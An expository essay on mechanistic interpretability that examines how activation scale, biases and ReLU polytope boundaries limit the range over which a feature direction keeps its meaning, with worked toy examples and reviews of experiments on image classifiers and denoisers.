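# Activation scale and the limits of feature interpretations in neural networks

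## Features as directions, and what activation scale means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained neural networks from the computations inside them. Much of this work assumes that a network represents properties of its input, called features, as directions in the space of its internal activations, and that a feature is more strongly present the further the activation extends along its direction. This assumption has been productive, but real networks are nonlinear, so a direction that represents one thing at ordinary activation sizes may represent something else when the activation is much larger or smaller. Researchers have therefore looked for the range of sizes within which the interpretation of a direction holds, partly in the hope of using activations outside that range as a warning of unpredictable behaviour.

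### Activation vectors and feature directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. In the simplest common design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For an incoming vector $h$, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is the bias. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs zero until the weighted sum exceeds 0.5.

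In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each reading. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this step to adjusting an audio signal to a standard level.

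One popular way to find a network's feature directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Researchers then often look up the inputs on which a direction is most active and name it after what those inputs share, so the name describes the direction at the top of its ordinary activation range.

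Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the directions view what has become its standard form. If features 1, 2 and so on are present in amounts $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The step from the input to the amounts can be highly nonlinear. Only the step from the amounts to the vector has to be linear. Among their reasons for expecting networks to work this way, two are mechanical: a neuron that matches a template fires more strongly the better the match, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with one weighted sum, where a nonlinear code would take more than one step.

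The direction carries the content and the length carries an amount, but it is unclear what the amount measures. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, loosely gloss it as "intensity", "uncertainty" and "strength of representation", which are different things. A higher value could mean that the network is more confident the feature is there, or that there is more of it in the input. *Codebook Features* (2023) raises this difficulty and adds that a value of 0.52, or one higher than 90% of inputs produce, does not settle whether the feature is present at all. For Beckmann and Queloz, the answer depends on the kind of feature. For a gradable property such as redness or loudness, the length tends to track degree. For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they think the length is better read as the strength of the evidence, or as how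 salient the bridge is for predicting the next token. The difference matters once activations become very large. Something can be redder than anything in the training data, but it is not obvious what ten times the usual maximum of "this text is about the bridge" could stand for.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave a stronger version of this view when he revisited the paper's definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He identified two properties that make a representation linear: features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. Each feature, or each point on a multidimensional feature, then forms a ray from zero that has the same meaning along its whole length, with no upper limit if the definition is taken literally.

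*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples. In one that bears directly on scale, small recurrent networks can store a token's position in concentric shells, like the layers of an onion, so that distance from the origin carries content. In such a network, the assumption that content depends only on direction fails at every scale.

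### Superposition and interference

If a layer had at least as many dimensions as features, the network could give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, and no feature would interfere with reading another. Networks appear to store many more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data in which each feature is usually absent. With five features and two dimensions, their network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When they made the features rarer, so that each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

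The price is interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If they have unit length, the dot product of two neighbours is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Suppose feature A is present at strength 1 and its neighbour B is absent. A detector that measures B by projecting onto B's direction still gets 0.31, a false trace of B. Here the nonlinearity earns its place. The output of B's detector is

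$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_B \cdot W_A\, x_A + b_B),$$

and with a bias of, say, −0.35 the sum is negative and the detector outputs zero. Features further round the pentagon give negative dot products, which the ReLU removes without any help from the bias. The arrangement works because features are rarely present together and because the false traces are small. "Small" is a statement about scale, and a fixed bias marks where small ends.

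### Three quantities that go by the name of scale

Writers on this subject use "scale", "magnitude" and "norm" for at least three different quantities. Let $\hat{d}$ be a vector of length 1 along a feature direction. One quantity is the length of the whole activation vector, $\|h\|$. Another is its projection on the direction, $\hat{d} \cdot h$, which can be negative. The last is the projection divided by the length, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and says how much of the activation lies along the direction. They can move separately, as a two-dimensional vector shows, with the first axis as the feature direction:

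| Change to the vector (3, 4) | Length | Projection | Projection ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Double the whole vector, to (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Add 6 along the direction, to (9, 4) | 9.8 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Add 8 at right angles to it, to (3, 12) | 12.4 | 3 | 0.24 |

Doubling the vector does not change the cosine. Adding a multiple of the feature direction, a common way to steer a language model, changes all three columns. In the last row, the feature is unchanged, but the vector is more than twice as long, so the feature makes up much less of it. A claim that a direction "fails at large scale" could be about any of these columns, and evidence for one version of the claim need not support another.

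Under superposition, the projection on a feature's direction is not the same as the amount $x_A$ in the equation above. If features A and B have unit-length directions at an angle $\theta$, the projection on A is $x_A + x_B \cos\theta$, which includes a contribution from B. The direction that writes a feature into the activation can also differ from the direction that best reads it out, so "the projection on the feature" is ambiguous unless we say which direction we mean. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles, and that they must line up closely only if both vectors have lengths near 1.

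A feature's value also depends on the choice of units. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), the feature vector represents both the direction and the strength of the encoding, and a separate number represents how far the feature is present. Doubling the vector and halving the number leaves the activation unchanged, so a feature value of 8 means little without the vector's length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that statements about lengths need a fixed unit, while statements about angles stay true under a uniform rescaling. It finds both kinds in a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts and used it as the direction for refusing requests. They added this vector to activations at its original length, which affects the result,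 and also removed its direction from activations, which doesn't depend on the length. Both interventions worked and served as evidence for one "refusal direction", but only the addition provides evidence about scale.

### Two routes to an unusual activation

An unusual activation can come from an input unlike the training data, or from a researcher who stops the computation at some layer, overwrites the vector and runs the later layers on the result. Black and colleagues did the latter by multiplying an image classifier's hidden activations by a constant. Anthropic did it to a single feature of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

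Interventions are cleaner experiments than changes to the input because they change one thing by a known amount, but they are also more artificial. Changing the input usually shifts many features together, but the network can produce the resulting activation vector, because the earlier layers computed it. A vector that a researcher sets directly may be one that no input produces. An intervention can therefore show that a direction loses its meaning at five times its usual projection without showing whether any input produces a projection that large.

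An activation can also be unusual without having an unusual scale. In the pentagon example, suppose both of B's neighbours are present at strength 1. Each adds 0.31 to the reading of B, and the sum of 0.62 is enough to overcome the bias of −0.35, so B's detector fires although B is absent. The combination is new, but no feature is stronger than usual. Elhage and colleagues warn of this case, in which more features are present at once than the superposition can accommodate and their interference adds up. Limits on the scale of individual features would not rule it out.

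### The missing range

Black and colleagues compared fully linear networks with networks that use ReLUs. In a fully linear network, leaving biases aside, multiplying one layer's activations by a constant multiplies the final scores by the same constant, so the class with the highest score stays the highest. In a network with ReLUs, the same operation pushes some later neurons above their thresholds and others below. The vector in a later layer can then point in a new direction, which means different features under the directions view. That view treats directions as valid everywhere, and they concluded that it needs "something like a 'distribution of validity'", outside which a direction no longer represents its feature. They wanted this in order to know when a model might behave unpredictably away from its training distribution.

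Some readers objected that the test was unfair, since nobody should expect meanings to survive so far outside a network's typical activations. Black and colleagues agreed, and replied that such limits were the reason for their project. I think this reply is right, because the objectors accept that there is a boundary but give no way to locate it. Elhage and colleagues had a related worry about safety. They wrote that an account of a model's mechanisms can support claims about what the model will never do only if it holds both across the full distribution of inputs and outside it.

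In the closest recent counterpart, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and evaluation distribution $D$. They count a feature as linearly represented if some linear readout recovers it with an average error over $D$ below a set tolerance. This definition makes such claims more rigorous, but it doesn't establish how far they hold beyond $D$. The average also hides rare failures. If one input in a thousand produces an oversized activation, and the readout is wrong on every one of those, accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points.

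Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that people often conflate: that a feature can be read from an activation, and that the rest of the network uses it. The output of a linear classifier with no bias depends only on the sign of $w \cdot h$, so multiplying $h$ by any positive number doesn't change it. But the later layers have thresholds, so they may compute something else at the new scale. A range of scales that matters for behaviour therefore has to concern whether the rest of the network uses the feature.

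### What a definition has to supply

A direction's validity range is the range of activation scales within which it keeps its interpretation. A useful definition needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Large activations get most of the attention, but the interpretation can also fail at small ones, even on ordinary inputs. In some of the small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues, a neuron's strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature and its weaker ones from a mixture, which matches what researchers had already seen in language models. A weak activation may reflect a small amount of the named feature or interference from others.

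One must also be able to compute the limits before seeing any failures, from something such as the network's weights or a record of its activations on training data. Saying only that the range ends where the direction loses its original meaning would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust a model on a new input.

The limits must also predict changes of meaning for directions and inputs that were not used to set them. These changes should be common outside the limits and rare inside. A very wide range will contain nearly every failure, while a very narrow one will wrongly flag half of ordinary use.

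A pair of numbers for each direction may be too simple. Black and colleagues point out that each combination of active features produces a different pattern of interference, which interacts differently with the nonlinearities. In the pentagon, the presence of B's other neighbour affects how strong A can become before B's detector misfires. The upper limit for A therefore depends on the rest of the vector, and any single figure for it is either an average or a worst case.

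## Why scaling an activation can change what later layers read

Multiplying the activation vector $h$ at some layer by a positive number $c$ doesn't change its direction. On the directions view, later layers should therefore read the same features from $ch$ as from $h$, only stronger or weaker. Whether they do depends mostly on the biases.

### Networks in which scale makes no difference

In a linear network without biases, the later layers amount to a single matrix $M$. Multiplying an activation $h$ by a number $c$ therefore multiplies the output by $c$, since $M(ch) = c\,(Mh)$. If the scores are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", multiplying the activation by ten changes them to 20 and 10, and the prediction is still "cat".

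Adding ReLUs does not break this. Multiplying a number by a positive constant cannot change its sign, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and the constant passes through one layer after another. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, used this argument to prove that a ReLU network without biases satisfies

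$$f(ch) = c\,f(h) \quad \text{for every } c \ge 0.$$

For positive $c$, the same neurons are active at every scale and each later activation vector keeps its direction. The network is still nonlinear, because its response to the sum of two vectors is generally not the sum of its responses to each, so nonlinearity alone doesn't make meaning depend on scale. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that two hidden layers are enough for such a network to approximate any continuous function with this scaling property, with arbitrarily small error relative to the input's length.

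Without biases, the boundaries at which neurons switch on all pass through the origin and divide the space into cones. A ray from the origin stays in one cone, so multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which neurons are on. In reply to a reader, Sharkey said that in this case polytopes, the regions the boundaries enclose, are essentially directions.

Scaling changes the classifier's confidence but not its prediction. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and scaling them to 10 and 5 raises it to 99.3%. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that scaling the input of a bias-free network is equivalent to changing the softmax's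 temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even without reordering them.

The invariance also holds only when the whole vector is scaled. If one feature grows while the others stay fixed, the vector's direction changes, which can change the prediction even in a bias-free network. Removing the biases would therefore not prevent a researcher from changing a model's prediction by adding a large multiple of one feature direction.

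### What biases do

With a bias, the constant no longer passes through the layer cleanly. It can still come out if the bias shrinks to compensate:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W(ch) + b) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b/c).$$

Repeating this step at every layer gives $f_b(ch) = c\,f_{b/c}(h)$, where $b$ stands for all the biases in the later layers. Multiplying an activation by ten therefore has the same effect on the prediction as dividing every later bias by ten.

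This identity implies that when $c$ is very small, the biases dominate and the output approaches $f_b(0)$, regardless of the activation's direction. When $c$ is very large, the biases have little effect, and the network behaves like one with the same weights and no biases. But the network learned those weights together with its biases, so they may work badly without them.

This effect doesn't require ReLUs either. For an activation of scale $s$, a linear network with biases might give one class a score of $2s$ and another a score of $s + 3$. The first class scores higher only when $s$ exceeds 3. Black and colleagues' contrast between linear and nonlinear networks therefore depended on leaving biases out of the linear case. With ReLUs, a bias can also set a neuron's output to zero at one scale but not at another, which can change which features reach the next layer.

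Geng and colleagues trained image classifiers in pairs that differed only in whether they had biases, then tested them on images multiplied by numbers from 1 down to 0.0001. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 network with biases classified 75.4% of the original images correctly, 66.7% at a quarter of the scale, 47.3% at a tenth and 3.4% at a fortieth. At a thousandth, its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as naming one class every time. The network without biases scored 73.8% at every scale, about 1.6 percentage points lower than the network with biases on the original images.

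The lower limit varied a lot between networks. At a quarter of the usual scale, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.6% to 19.9%, while a small network that read handwritten digits lost about one percentage point. Geng and colleagues lowered the limit by training the networks with biases on scaled images too. These networks then roughly matched the bias-free ones down to a hundredth of the usual scale, but still did poorly at a thousandth. The experiments scaled the input rather than a hidden layer, but the same algebra applies to any layer and those after it.

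Other components can act as biases. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, subtracts a stored average from each activation, so Geng and colleagues had to remove or replace it to get exact invariance. Transformer normalisation layers behave differently because they compute their statistics from the current vector.

Mohan and colleagues studied networks that remove noise from images. For a given set of active neurons, such a network's output is $A_y y + b_y$, where $y$ is the noisy image, the matrix $A_y$ combines the weights, and the "net bias" $b_y$ combines the effects of all the biases. In networks trained on a limited range of noise levels, the net bias stayed small within that range and grew steeply beyond it, where performance also collapsed. One network trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, did badly at 90, while the same architecture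 without biases performed about as well as the best methods of the time.

Extra noise is not a pure change of scale, since it also turns the vector, but the invariance helps explain the result. If $x$ is the clean image and $n$ is noise of strength 90, then

$$f(x + n) = 9\,f(x/9 + n/9).$$

For a bias-free network, the unfamiliar noise is equivalent to familiar noise of strength 10 on an image with a ninth of the usual contrast. The equation doesn't guarantee good results on such faint images, but the network evidently handled them well. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer design trained on noise levels up to about 64. Its score on a standard measure of image quality fell smoothly from 28.9 decibels at noise level 65 to 22.8 at 150 and 20.0 at 200. The paper attributes this to the scaling property.

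Smooth activation functions add a dependence on scale that remains even without biases. GELU, which many transformers use, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. It maps 0.1 to 0.054 and 1 to 0.84, so a tenfold increase in input gives nearly sixteen times the output. It maps −1 to −0.16 but −10 to almost zero, so scaling up a negative input can make a neuron's small negative output all but vanish. Close to zero, GELU roughly halves its input, and far from zero it is nearly a ReLU. A bias-free GELU network therefore behaves like a linear network when activations are very small and like a bias-free ReLU network when they are very large. In between, its neurons switch gradually. Black and colleagues describe this as soft membership of the regions, with the network applying a weighted blend of the regions' maps.

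### A worked example with two features

Superposition gives a network a reason to want biases, because a threshold can silence interference. The smallest case that shows both the benefit and the cost has two features, whose directions $A$ and $B$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. Each feature has a detector that takes the projection on its direction and subtracts 0.5:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(A \cdot h - 0.5), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(B \cdot h - 0.5).$$

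The network computes a score of $a$ for class A and $5b$ for class B, so class B requires less evidence than class A. This might be sensible for a faint but important feature.

Suppose feature A is present at strength $s$ and feature B is absent, so $h = sA$. The projection on A is $s$, and the projection on B is $0.3s$, all of which is interference from A.

| $s$ | $a$ (score for A) | $b$ | $5b$ (score for B) | Prediction | Scores for A and B without biases |
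|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None (tie) | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | A | 3 and 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | B | 5 and 7.5 |

Detector A outputs zero until $s$ exceeds 0.5. Detector B starts to respond falsely when $0.3s$ exceeds 0.5, at about $s = 1.67$. Above that point, B's score rises by 1.5 for each unit of $s$, while A's rises by only 1. The scores are equal when $s - 0.5 = 5(0.3s - 0.5)$, which gives $s = 4$. Above $s = 4$, the network predicts B even though the input contains only A.

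If we delete the biases and keep the weights, the scores are $s$ and $1.5s$, so the network wrongly predicts B at every scale. The threshold of 0.5 makes the correct prediction possible by suppressing the interference. But the threshold is fixed while the interference grows with $s$, so the prediction is correct only over a limited range of scales. By the identity above, an activation with $s = 5$ is equivalent to one with $s = 1$ in a network whose thresholds are 0.1, which is too low to suppress interference of 0.3.

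Raising the threshold raises both ends of the range by the same factor. With a threshold $t$ in place of 0.5, the prediction is A from $s = t$ to $s = 8t$. Doubling the threshold moves the range from 0.5–4 to 1–8, so the network predicts A for some stronger activations but no longer does for some weaker ones. If class B's score is $w$ times $b$ and the cosine is $k$, the upper limit is $(w-1)/(wk-1)$ times the lower one, provided $wk$ is greater than 1. With $w = 10$ the ratio drops from 8 to 4.5, and with $w = 3$ there is no upper limit because B's score never exceeds A's.

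Training may produce a threshold that is barely high enough to block interference. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features had strengths between 0 and 1 in the training data. In their formula for the training error, interference adds no error once the bias pushes it below zero, but a more negative bias makes the readings of features that are present too low. Training therefore favours a bias just large enough to cancel the interference at the strengths in the training data. In the pentagon described earlier, where neighbouring features had a cosine of 0.31, a bias of −0.35 no longer cancels the interference once a feature's strength reaches 1.13, only slightly above the training maximum.

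The example is artificial in that two features in two dimensions need not interfere. A detector for B could use a direction at right angles to A and would then read nothing from A at any scale. But when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, not every detector can avoid all the other features this way. A network could also learn different weights that work without thresholds, as the bias-free image classifiers evidently did, so deleting the biases from a trained network is a harsher change than training one without them.

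### Three different ranges for the same direction

In this example, the upper limit of direction A's validity range depends on what "keeps its meaning" requires. If it requires only that detector A responds when feature A is present, the range starts at 0.5 and has no upper limit. If it also requires that no other detector responds falsely, the range ends at 1.67. If it instead requires that the network makes the right prediction, the range ends at 4.

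These requirements suit different purposes. Someone monitoring a model through detector A may need only the first. Someone explaining how the later layers work needs the second, because above 1.67 any account of those layers has to include a response to a feature that isn't there. The prediction is the easiest of these to test from outside, but between 1.67 and 4 it stays the same even though the detector outputs $(a, b)$ point in a different direction.

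The size of the change within the network also doesn't show how much it matters. At $s = 1$ the vector $(a, b)$ lies exactly along the first axis. It has turned by about 9° at $s = 3$ and 13° at $s = 5$, and it never turns by more than 17°. The extra 4° between 3 and 5 flips the prediction only because the last layer gives $b$ so much weight. If that weight were 3, the vector would turn by the same amount but the prediction would never change. A measure of validity based only on how far later activations move would therefore give both networks the same score.

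### Behaviour at very large scales

Along the ray in the example, neurons switch only at $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1.67$. Beyond $s = 1.67$, both scores are straight lines in $s$, and the prediction flips at $s = 4$ because the steeper line overtakes the other. No neuron switches there, so counting switches would not detect this change.

The neurons of a ReLU network divide the activation space into finitely many regions, and within each region the network applies one affine map, multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that any ray from the origin ends in a single region. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one, and from there on the network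 applies the same affine map.

Their main theorem concerns a classifier's confidence on that final stretch. It covers networks of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, including those with max or average pooling. If the matrix of the affine map has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input $x$, the softmax probability of some class at $\alpha x$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

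The proof is short. Let the map on the last region be $Vz + r$, and let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ for class $k$. The score of class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + r_k$. Because the rows differ, one class $m$ has a strictly larger $v_k \cdot x$ than all the others, except for inputs $x$ in a set of zero volume. Its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} \exp\big(\alpha\,(v_k - v_m)\cdot x + r_k - r_m\big)}.$$

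Every $(v_k - v_m)\cdot x$ is negative, so as $\alpha$ grows each exponential shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1, whatever the constants $r_k$ are. Together with the scaling identity, this shows that for large enough $\alpha$ the network predicts the class it would predict for $x$ with the same weights and no biases.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless its output is constant. The theorem is about inputs to a network, but it also applies to a scaled hidden activation, because the layers after that activation are themselves a network. The theorem implies that confidence in the winning class rises whether or not that class is correct. In the two-feature example, the network's confidence in the correct class peaks at 76%, where detector B starts to respond. Its confidence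 in the wrong class is 95% at $s = 10$ and 99.97% at $s = 20$.

Dividing all scores by a fixed temperature before the softmax only postpones the rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance between the input and stored examples. Far from all the examples, these scores approach zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal. The overconfidence therefore comes from how ReLU networks extend beyond their data, and other classifiers need not share it.

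In one experiment, researchers scaled up images of random noise to find the smallest multiple at which a trained classifier became 99.9% confident. The median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. But when the researchers mapped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. A training method they devised to penalise confidence on noise raised the median multiple to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the digits, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

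The theorem doesn't establish how far out the last region begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that trained ReLU networks become almost linear along rays from the origin as soon as they leave the range of their training data. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. They proved a version of this for infinitely wide two-layer networks under idealised training, in which the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance along the ray. A network can therefore extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data cover all directions, but it gets a quadratic function wrong.

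GELU networks can behave in much the same way at large scales. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained one with 64 hidden neurons to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. A single GELU neuron flattens out on one side, but this network had neurons with positive input weights and neurons with negative ones, and it grew linearly on both sides. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides. Rocha and colleagues restrict this account of divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which excludes transformers.

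## Polytope boundaries as the limits of a direction's meaning

In a ReLU network, the map that later layers apply to an activation can change only at polytope boundaries, where a neuron switches on or off. Black and colleagues proposed that a direction keeps its meaning until the scaled activation has crossed many of these boundaries. Their experiments on an image classifier gave this some support below the usual activation scale, but above that scale the predicted class often changed even with few boundaries nearby.

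### Polytopes and spline codes

A neuron in the next layer switches on or off where $w \cdot h + b = 0$. The activation vectors $h$ that satisfy this equation form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The boundaries of a layer's neurons divide the space into the convex regions described earlier, called polytopes. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet those of earlier neurons, because the map from $h$ to the later neurons changes there.

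Each polytope has a spline code, a list of binary digits with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. In the earlier two-feature example, the code for detectors A and B is 00 until $s = 0.5$, then 10 until $s = 1.67$, and 11 after that. The polytope density between two points is the number of digits in which their codes differ (the Hamming distance) divided by the straight-line distance between the points. In the example, the density is 1 between $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, where two neurons switch over a distance of 2, and 0 between $s = 2$ and $s = 10$. The calculation uses only the endpoints, so it misses a neuron in a later layer that switches on and off again between them.

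With $N$ neurons there could be up to $2^N$ codes. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that the actual number is usually far smaller, both before and during training. Listing them all is still infeasible for most networks. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), a parallel algorithm can do it for networks with thousands of neurons, but most modern networks are larger. InceptionV1, the image classifier that Black and colleagues used, has a layer with 40,768 input values, so they compared the codes of sampled points.

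*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds six common definitions of a "linear region". Polytopes here are activation regions, one for each on/off pattern that occurs. Two polytopes can have different on/off patterns but the same map, for instance if the neuron that separates them has no effect on the output. A count of boundaries can therefore include some where the map stays the same.

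### The argument from boundaries to meaning

The network applies a single affine map within a polytope, so Black and colleagues expect directions there to be interpretable and unaffected by scale. If the map is $Vz + r$, moving one unit along $\hat{d}$ changes the output by $V\hat{d}$ anywhere in the polytope, so the effect of a step doesn't depend on scale. The prediction still can, and in the two-feature example it changes at $s = 4$, well inside the last polytope.

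They then argue that neighbouring polytopes apply similar maps, because only one neuron separates them. The difference has a simple form. Let $u$ be the vector of weights with which $h$ reaches that neuron through the active neurons before it, and let $v$ be the effect of one unit of the neuron's output on the final scores. When the neuron switches on, the matrix changes by

$$V' - V = v\,u^\top.$$

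Only the slopes of the scores change at the boundary; the scores themselves are continuous because the neuron's output is zero there. The size of the change, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), is $\|v\|\,\|u\|$. It is small unless the weights are unusually large, an exception Black and colleagues state explicitly. They suggest using this norm to compare the maps of two polytopes, but they argue for the similarity without measuring it.

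The next premise is that, on average, crossing many boundaries changes the map a lot. How much the map changes depends on how the individual changes combine. A hundred changes of equal size that point the same way add up to a hundred times the size of one. If they are at right angles to one another, the total is only ten times the size of one, and changes in opposite directions cancel.

The last premise links a large change of map to a change of meaning. Black and colleagues give two reasons to expect training to put boundaries where meanings differ. First, thresholds suppress interference between features whose directions are not at right angles, so boundaries should lie between those features. Second, ReLUs fold the activation space, which lets later layers separate classes that no flat boundary could separate before. If this is right, dense boundaries should separate images of different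 classes, and scaling an activation should change the predicted class where the activation crosses dense boundaries.

### Density between images

Black and colleagues found that polytope boundaries were denser between the activation vectors of two images from different classes than between those of two images from the same class. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave $t(1873.3) = -14.7$ and $p = 3.8 \times 10^{-46}$. Such a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the difference is large. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and their plot starts at 80% of the average density to make it visible.

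They found no such difference in an untrained network. In the trained network, the difference grew in layers closer to the output, as they had expected. Two photographs of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that early layers represent, but both contain fur, a tail and a dog's face.

However, geometry could account for some of the difference. Suppose a layer has randomly oriented boundaries that all pass through the origin. The share of them that separates two vectors is then proportional to the angle $\theta$ between the vectors, while the straight-line distance between two vectors of equal length is proportional to $\sin(\theta/2)$. As the angle increases, the share grows faster than the distance, so the density is about 8% higher between vectors 90° apart than between vectors 45° apart. Images of different classes tend to produce activations further apart in angle, especially in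 late layers, so the density between them would be higher even if the boundaries were unrelated to meaning. The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because its activations for different inputs converged on nearly the same output.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They moved along an arc from one image's activation to another's, and used 150 random points near each point on the arc to estimate the density there. In the early layer inception3a, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most. They describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative. In later layers, averaged over 200 such paths, the density fell along the way instead.

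### Density along a scaled activation

When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden-layer activations that a photograph of a cougar had produced, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. They report that when scaling changed the predicted class, the new class was quite often, though not always, related to the old one. They take this as a reason to modify the view that features are directions rather than abandon it.

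They then plotted the density near the scaled vector alongside the class scores, using inception3a. The density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector, then declined as the scale increased further. The same peak appeared in every direction they tried, including random Gaussian ones, but not in an untrained network. They describe the boundaries as forming a shell around the origin.

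The class changes didn't match this pattern, because many occurred at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues therefore say their prediction was only partly supported, and conclude that boundaries seem to mark just the inner limit of the range of scales in which a direction keeps its meaning.

A peak at half the original scale marks a lower limit only if the network starts to fail near that scale. Geng and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with biases that kept most of its accuracy at a quarter of the usual scale. They used a different network and scaled its inputs rather than its hidden activations, but their result shows that a classifier can still work below half scale.

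### Where the shell comes from

Black and colleagues suspected that the shell reflects a property of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a sphere's volume lies close to its surface. That property describes where random points fall, however, and a ray meets boundaries at distances that depend on the biases. At a multiple $c$ of the original activation, a neuron in the next layer has the total $c\,(w \cdot h) + b$, so it switches at

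$$c = -\frac{b}{w \cdot h},$$

provided this is positive. In a random direction, $w \cdot h$ varies between neurons roughly like a normal variable with some standard deviation $\sigma$. If all biases have the same size $|b|$, the density along the ray is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2c^2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is almost zero near the origin, peaks at $c = |b|/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$ and then falls off roughly as $1/c^2$. A peak at half the original scale requires biases of about $0.71\sigma$. If one instead counts boundaries in all directions around the scaled vector, the peak lies at $|b|/\sigma$ and the decline is slower.

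Even without any features, biases and random directions are enough to produce a shell. The model is crude, since it covers one layer and gives every bias the same size. If the biases followed a bell curve around zero, the density would be highest at the origin and there would be no shell. The peak may reflect the distribution of biases more than it reflects meaning.

The same reasoning offers a simpler explanation for the untrained network's result. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used has batch normalisation, whose stored average and shift both start at zero. Unless another layer supplies biases, no neuron in the untrained network switches on or off along a ray, as in the bias-free networks described earlier. The comparison between trained and untrained networks therefore can't separate the effect of learned features from that of learned biases. An untrained network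 with biases as large as the trained one's would be a better control.

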